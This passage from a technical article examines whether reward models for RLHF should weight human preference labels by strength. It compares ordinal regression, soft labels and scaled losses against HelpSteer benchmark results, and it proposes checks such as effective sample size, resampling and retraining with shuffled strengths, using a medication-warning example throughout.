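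This removes some guesswork, but it doesn't guarantee that strength will count in proportion to the labels. The version that performed best maximizes the probability of the observed labels, and it again caps each label's pull at 1. With boundaries at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 on both sides of zero, B wins the medication question by 0.43. If we double the boundaries to 1, 3 and 5, A wins by 0.08. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that the boundaries can grow without limit when the model fits every label correctly, so they add a penalty that keeps the boundaries small. Engineers set the size of that penalty, and in a close case their choice could affect who wins.

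The method also learns one set of boundaries for everybody. It can account for people in general using "much better" sparingly, but not for differences between raters, such as Ana rarely using it and Ben using it all the time.

Liu and colleagues take another approach, called soft labels. They turn each answer into a target probability between 0 and 1 and train the reward model to predict it. To give the labels a definite meaning, they suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that response.

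That instruction is clear, but it asks participants to forecast other people's votes. Someone who cares a great deal about a warning but thinks opinion is evenly split should answer "about the same". The theory also assumes that the labels average out to the true share of people who prefer each response. Under that assumption, Liu and colleagues prove that binary and finer labels have the same expected loss, so a finer scale reduces noise in small datasets but doesn't change what the model would learn from unlimited data. The assumption rules out the case in which a minority cares more. In the medication example, if the participants used the labels for how strongly they felt, the average target would be 0.45 (0.75 from each of the 60 and 0 from each of the 40), while the true share is 0.60.

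### Ratings against graded comparisons

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues ran the most careful early test of these losses in 2024. They wanted to know whether reward models learn better from ratings of single responses or from graded comparisons. No public dataset had both for the same material, so they collected both. Their annotators rated each of two responses from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, then chose among six graded preferences, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". Annotators could not choose a tie, but they could mark both responses invalid.

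The researchers trained 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 as reward models and scored them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the model has to pick the better of two responses.

| Training method | RewardBench, trained from the base model | RewardBench, starting from the ratings model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | |
| Binary | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
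| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Ratings and scaled comparisons did about equally well, and combining them did best. (Extrapolating the model's weights then raised the top score to 94.1.) Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters less than using all the information in it. When training started from the base model, the margin loss did no better than the binary loss, which fits the calculation above.

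The differences are small, however. Each score has a sampling error of roughly half a point, and for every method the researchers reported the highest-scoring of several saved versions on RewardBench itself. Chatbots trained with the three comparison losses in DPO scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena-Hard, with a margin of error of almost 3 points. Switching from DPO to an online reinforcement learning method raised the score to 85.0, so preference strength made little difference compared with the choice of training algorithm.

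*Llama 2* reports that the margin improved accuracy for helpfulness, especially when two responses were clearly different. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) says that Meta then removed the margin because it helped less as the amount of data grew.

Giving strong labels more weight could also raise accuracy even if stronger preferences didn't deserve more weight. Llama 2's helpfulness model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the pairs from Meta's own helpfulness data that they had labeled "significantly better", but on only 54.7% of those labeled "negligibly better". Strong labels are easier to predict and probably contain fewer mistakes, which Wang and colleagues mention as a side benefit of the scaled loss. Part of the effect of weighting them more heavily is therefore to reduce the influence of labeling mistakes.

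### Larger datasets and newer losses

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Annotators needed a relevant degree for scientific questions, work experience for code and fluency for tasks in other languages. The team used the scaled loss for its conventional reward models, which give a score without first writing a critique. The best one scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, a harder successor to RewardBench, and 73.7% on JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The same base model trained on the 2024 data scored 77.3% and 68.6%. Since the loss was the same, the gain came from the new comparisons rather than a better use of preference strength.

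Liu and colleagues tested finer labels more directly. They generated all the labels from an existing reward model's scores so that they could express the same preferences on different scales. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for two small models.

| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
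| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the improvement came from adding a middle option, as it did when Ali and colleagues merged the answers on their toxicity scale. Separating slight from clear preferences added less than a point for Llama and produced no visible gain for Gemma.

In the tests by Afsharrad and colleagues, the best loss depended on the model and the data. They trained three base models on each of the two HelpSteer datasets and scored them on two benchmarks, for twelve comparisons in all. Ordinal regression with symmetric boundaries performed best in seven, the scaled loss in two, and the margin loss, soft labels and another version of ordinal regression in one each. That is a good result for the new method, but a developer could not assume it would perform best on a new dataset.

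They also checked whether the model had learned preference strength. On 448 test comparisons with seven possible labels, it predicted the exact label 30% of the time and came within one step 73% of the time. When they took models trained with the older losses and fitted label boundaries afterwards, at most 16% of predictions were exact. In another test, they moved strength labels by one step before training. Even with every label moved, the average RewardBench score stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for clean data. This shows robustness to noise, as they say, but it also means that a good RewardBench score is weak evidence that a model has learned how strong people's preferences are.

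*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey, used the HelpSteer3 data to estimate how much preference strength adds to a binary choice. It found that binary choices already contain most of the information needed to recover the combined preference. But the combined preference here was the majority's choice, and knowing how strongly people felt could hardly improve a prediction of which side had more people. Strength may still matter to a developer who wants to know which side cares more.

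### Why a benchmark gain is not a fairer result

All the human strength labels in these tests came from annotators judging quality. In 2024, Wang and colleagues told their annotators to choose "much better" if one answer was correct and the other wasn't, and "slightly better" for minor differences or matters of taste. Under those instructions, an annotator who detests a chatty tone should still call a plainer answer only slightly better. The label measures the size of a flaw according to a shared guide, whereas participants in a public consultation are asked how much something matters to them.

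The two tasks also treat disagreement differently. In the 2024 data, three to five people judged each pair. The researchers kept the three most similar answers, averaged them, and removed the pair if those three differed by more than two steps. They also removed the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero. Agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.88, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

If three people on a panel want the medication warning and label A "slightly better", while two don't want it and label B "much better", keeping only the three most similar labels would drop both labels for B. The pair would enter the dataset as a mild preference for A, even though the average of all five signed strengths is −0.6, which favors B.

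Filtering made sense for Wang and colleagues' purpose. Their best model's RewardBench score fell from 93.7 to 92.7 when they kept the disputed pairs, and to 92.3 when they also used every annotation. Each RewardBench task has one right answer, so an outlying answer is usually a mistake. A question about how an assistant should behave may have no right answer, in which case outlying answers are part of what the developer set out to collect.

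*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists choices developers make in handling annotators' answers, including whether to preserve disagreement and whether to drop annotators who give too many unexpected answers. It finds that developers often justify these choices only partly or not at all. In a public consultation, the developer should at least publish the choices, since filtering annotators can change which option wins, just as the voting rule can.

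### Checks on the weighted data

The easiest checks need no training. A developer can start by adding up each participant's weight over all their answers and calculating what share of the total weight belongs to the tenth of participants with the most. If everyone counted equally, that share would be 10%. In the medication example, with strengths of 1 and 3, it is 30 out of 180, or 17%.

A related figure is the effective sample size, which survey statisticians use to describe how much unequal weights reduce the precision of an average:

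$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If all the weights are equal, this equals the number of participants. The next table shows both measures for different ways of weighting the same 100 people. The last row is the earlier case in which one supporter claimed $262 instead of $1.

| Weights | Share held by the top tenth | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone 1 | 10% | 100 |
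| 60 people at 1, 40 at 3 | 17% | 77 |
| 60 people at 0.1, 40 at 0.8 | 21% | 55 |
| 60 people at 1, 40 at 10 | 22% | 52 |
| 59 people at $1, one at $262, 40 at $8 | 52% | 6 |

A drop in effective sample size to 77 is a small loss for keeping preference strength in the data. If it drops to 6, the consultation is about as precise as a survey of six people, and a single answer decides the result. The developer should count participants rather than labels, because 100 people who each judge 50 pairs produce 5,000 labels but are still a sample of 100.

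The formula assumes that weights are unrelated to opinions, which is false here, so it can warn of uncertainty but not fully measure it. Resampling measures uncertainty better. The developer draws 100 participants at random from the list, with repeats allowed, finds the winner, and does this a thousand times. With strengths of 1 and 3, B wins whenever more than 25 of the 100 people drawn are opponents. The expected number of opponents is 40, with a standard deviation of about 5, so B would win nearly every time.

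Next, the developer should check whether differences in strength reflect annotator groups' styles of answering. In Wang and colleagues' 2025 data, labels in the English and code sections clustered around "better" on each side, while those in the multilingual section clustered near the middle. Different companies had recruited the annotators for these sections, and the researchers suspect that one trained people to give firmer judgments. Easier prompts are another possible cause. Training by the company can't be the whole explanation, because the company with the firmer labels had also supplied the 2024 annotators, whose answers clustered near the middle. Whatever the cause, the scaled loss gives "better" twice the weight of "slightly better", so the group with firmer labels has more influence on the model.

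A developer can check for this in a consultation by comparing the average strength that each age group, region or language group reports across all questions, including a few trivial ones. Suppose all 40 opponents, and none of the 60 supporters, come from a region where people's labels are twice as strong on every question. Dividing the opponents' labels by 2 reduces B's total from 120 to 60, which ties it with A. The developer can't tell from the data whether to make this correction, but will know that the result depends on it and can report both totals.

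### Checks on the trained model

Training again with shuffled strengths shows whether the strengths affected the model. The developer keeps every participant's choice of A or B, randomly reassigns the strengths among the answers, and trains a second model in the same way. In the medication example, each side then has an average strength of 1.8. The weighted totals are 108 for A and 72 for B, and the scaled loss gives a gap of +0.41, compared with −0.69 with the real strengths. If the real and shuffled models behave alike, the strengths had no effect, regardless of benchmark scores. A few shuffles are necessary because two training runs can differ by chance.

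Two kinds of shuffle are useful. Shuffling strengths across all participants removes every link between strength and opinion. Shuffling them only within each person's own answers keeps each participant's total weight but removes information about which questions that person cares about. If B wins the warning question with the real data and after the within-person shuffle, but loses after the full shuffle, B wins because people who prefer it use strong labels for everything. Those labels could reflect real intensity or, equally, a style of answering.

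The last check compares the trained model's behavior with the winner that the developer's chosen rule picks directly from the answers. A reward model can learn the right winner while the chatbot barely changes. In standard RLHF, a penalty keeps the chatbot close to its starting point. If it chooses only between A and B, the ideal result of training is

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{P_0(A)}{P_0(B)}\; e^{(r_A - r_B)/\tau}$$

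where *P*₀ is the starting model's probability and *τ* is the size of the penalty. Suppose the chatbot adds the warning 90% of the time before training, and the scaled loss has given a gap of −0.69. With *τ* = 1, the trained chatbot still adds it 82% of the time. With *τ* = 0.1, it adds the warning less than 1% of the time. The participants' answers are the same in both cases.

The developer should run this comparison on new questions about medicines, mainly on issues where the vote and the weighted total disagree, because a model that ignored strength would pass on all the others. The test set should also include a few questions about dangerous combinations of medicines. Forty people who strongly object to routine warnings may never have been asked about such combinations, but a model trained on their heavily weighted answers could learn to leave out those warnings too.
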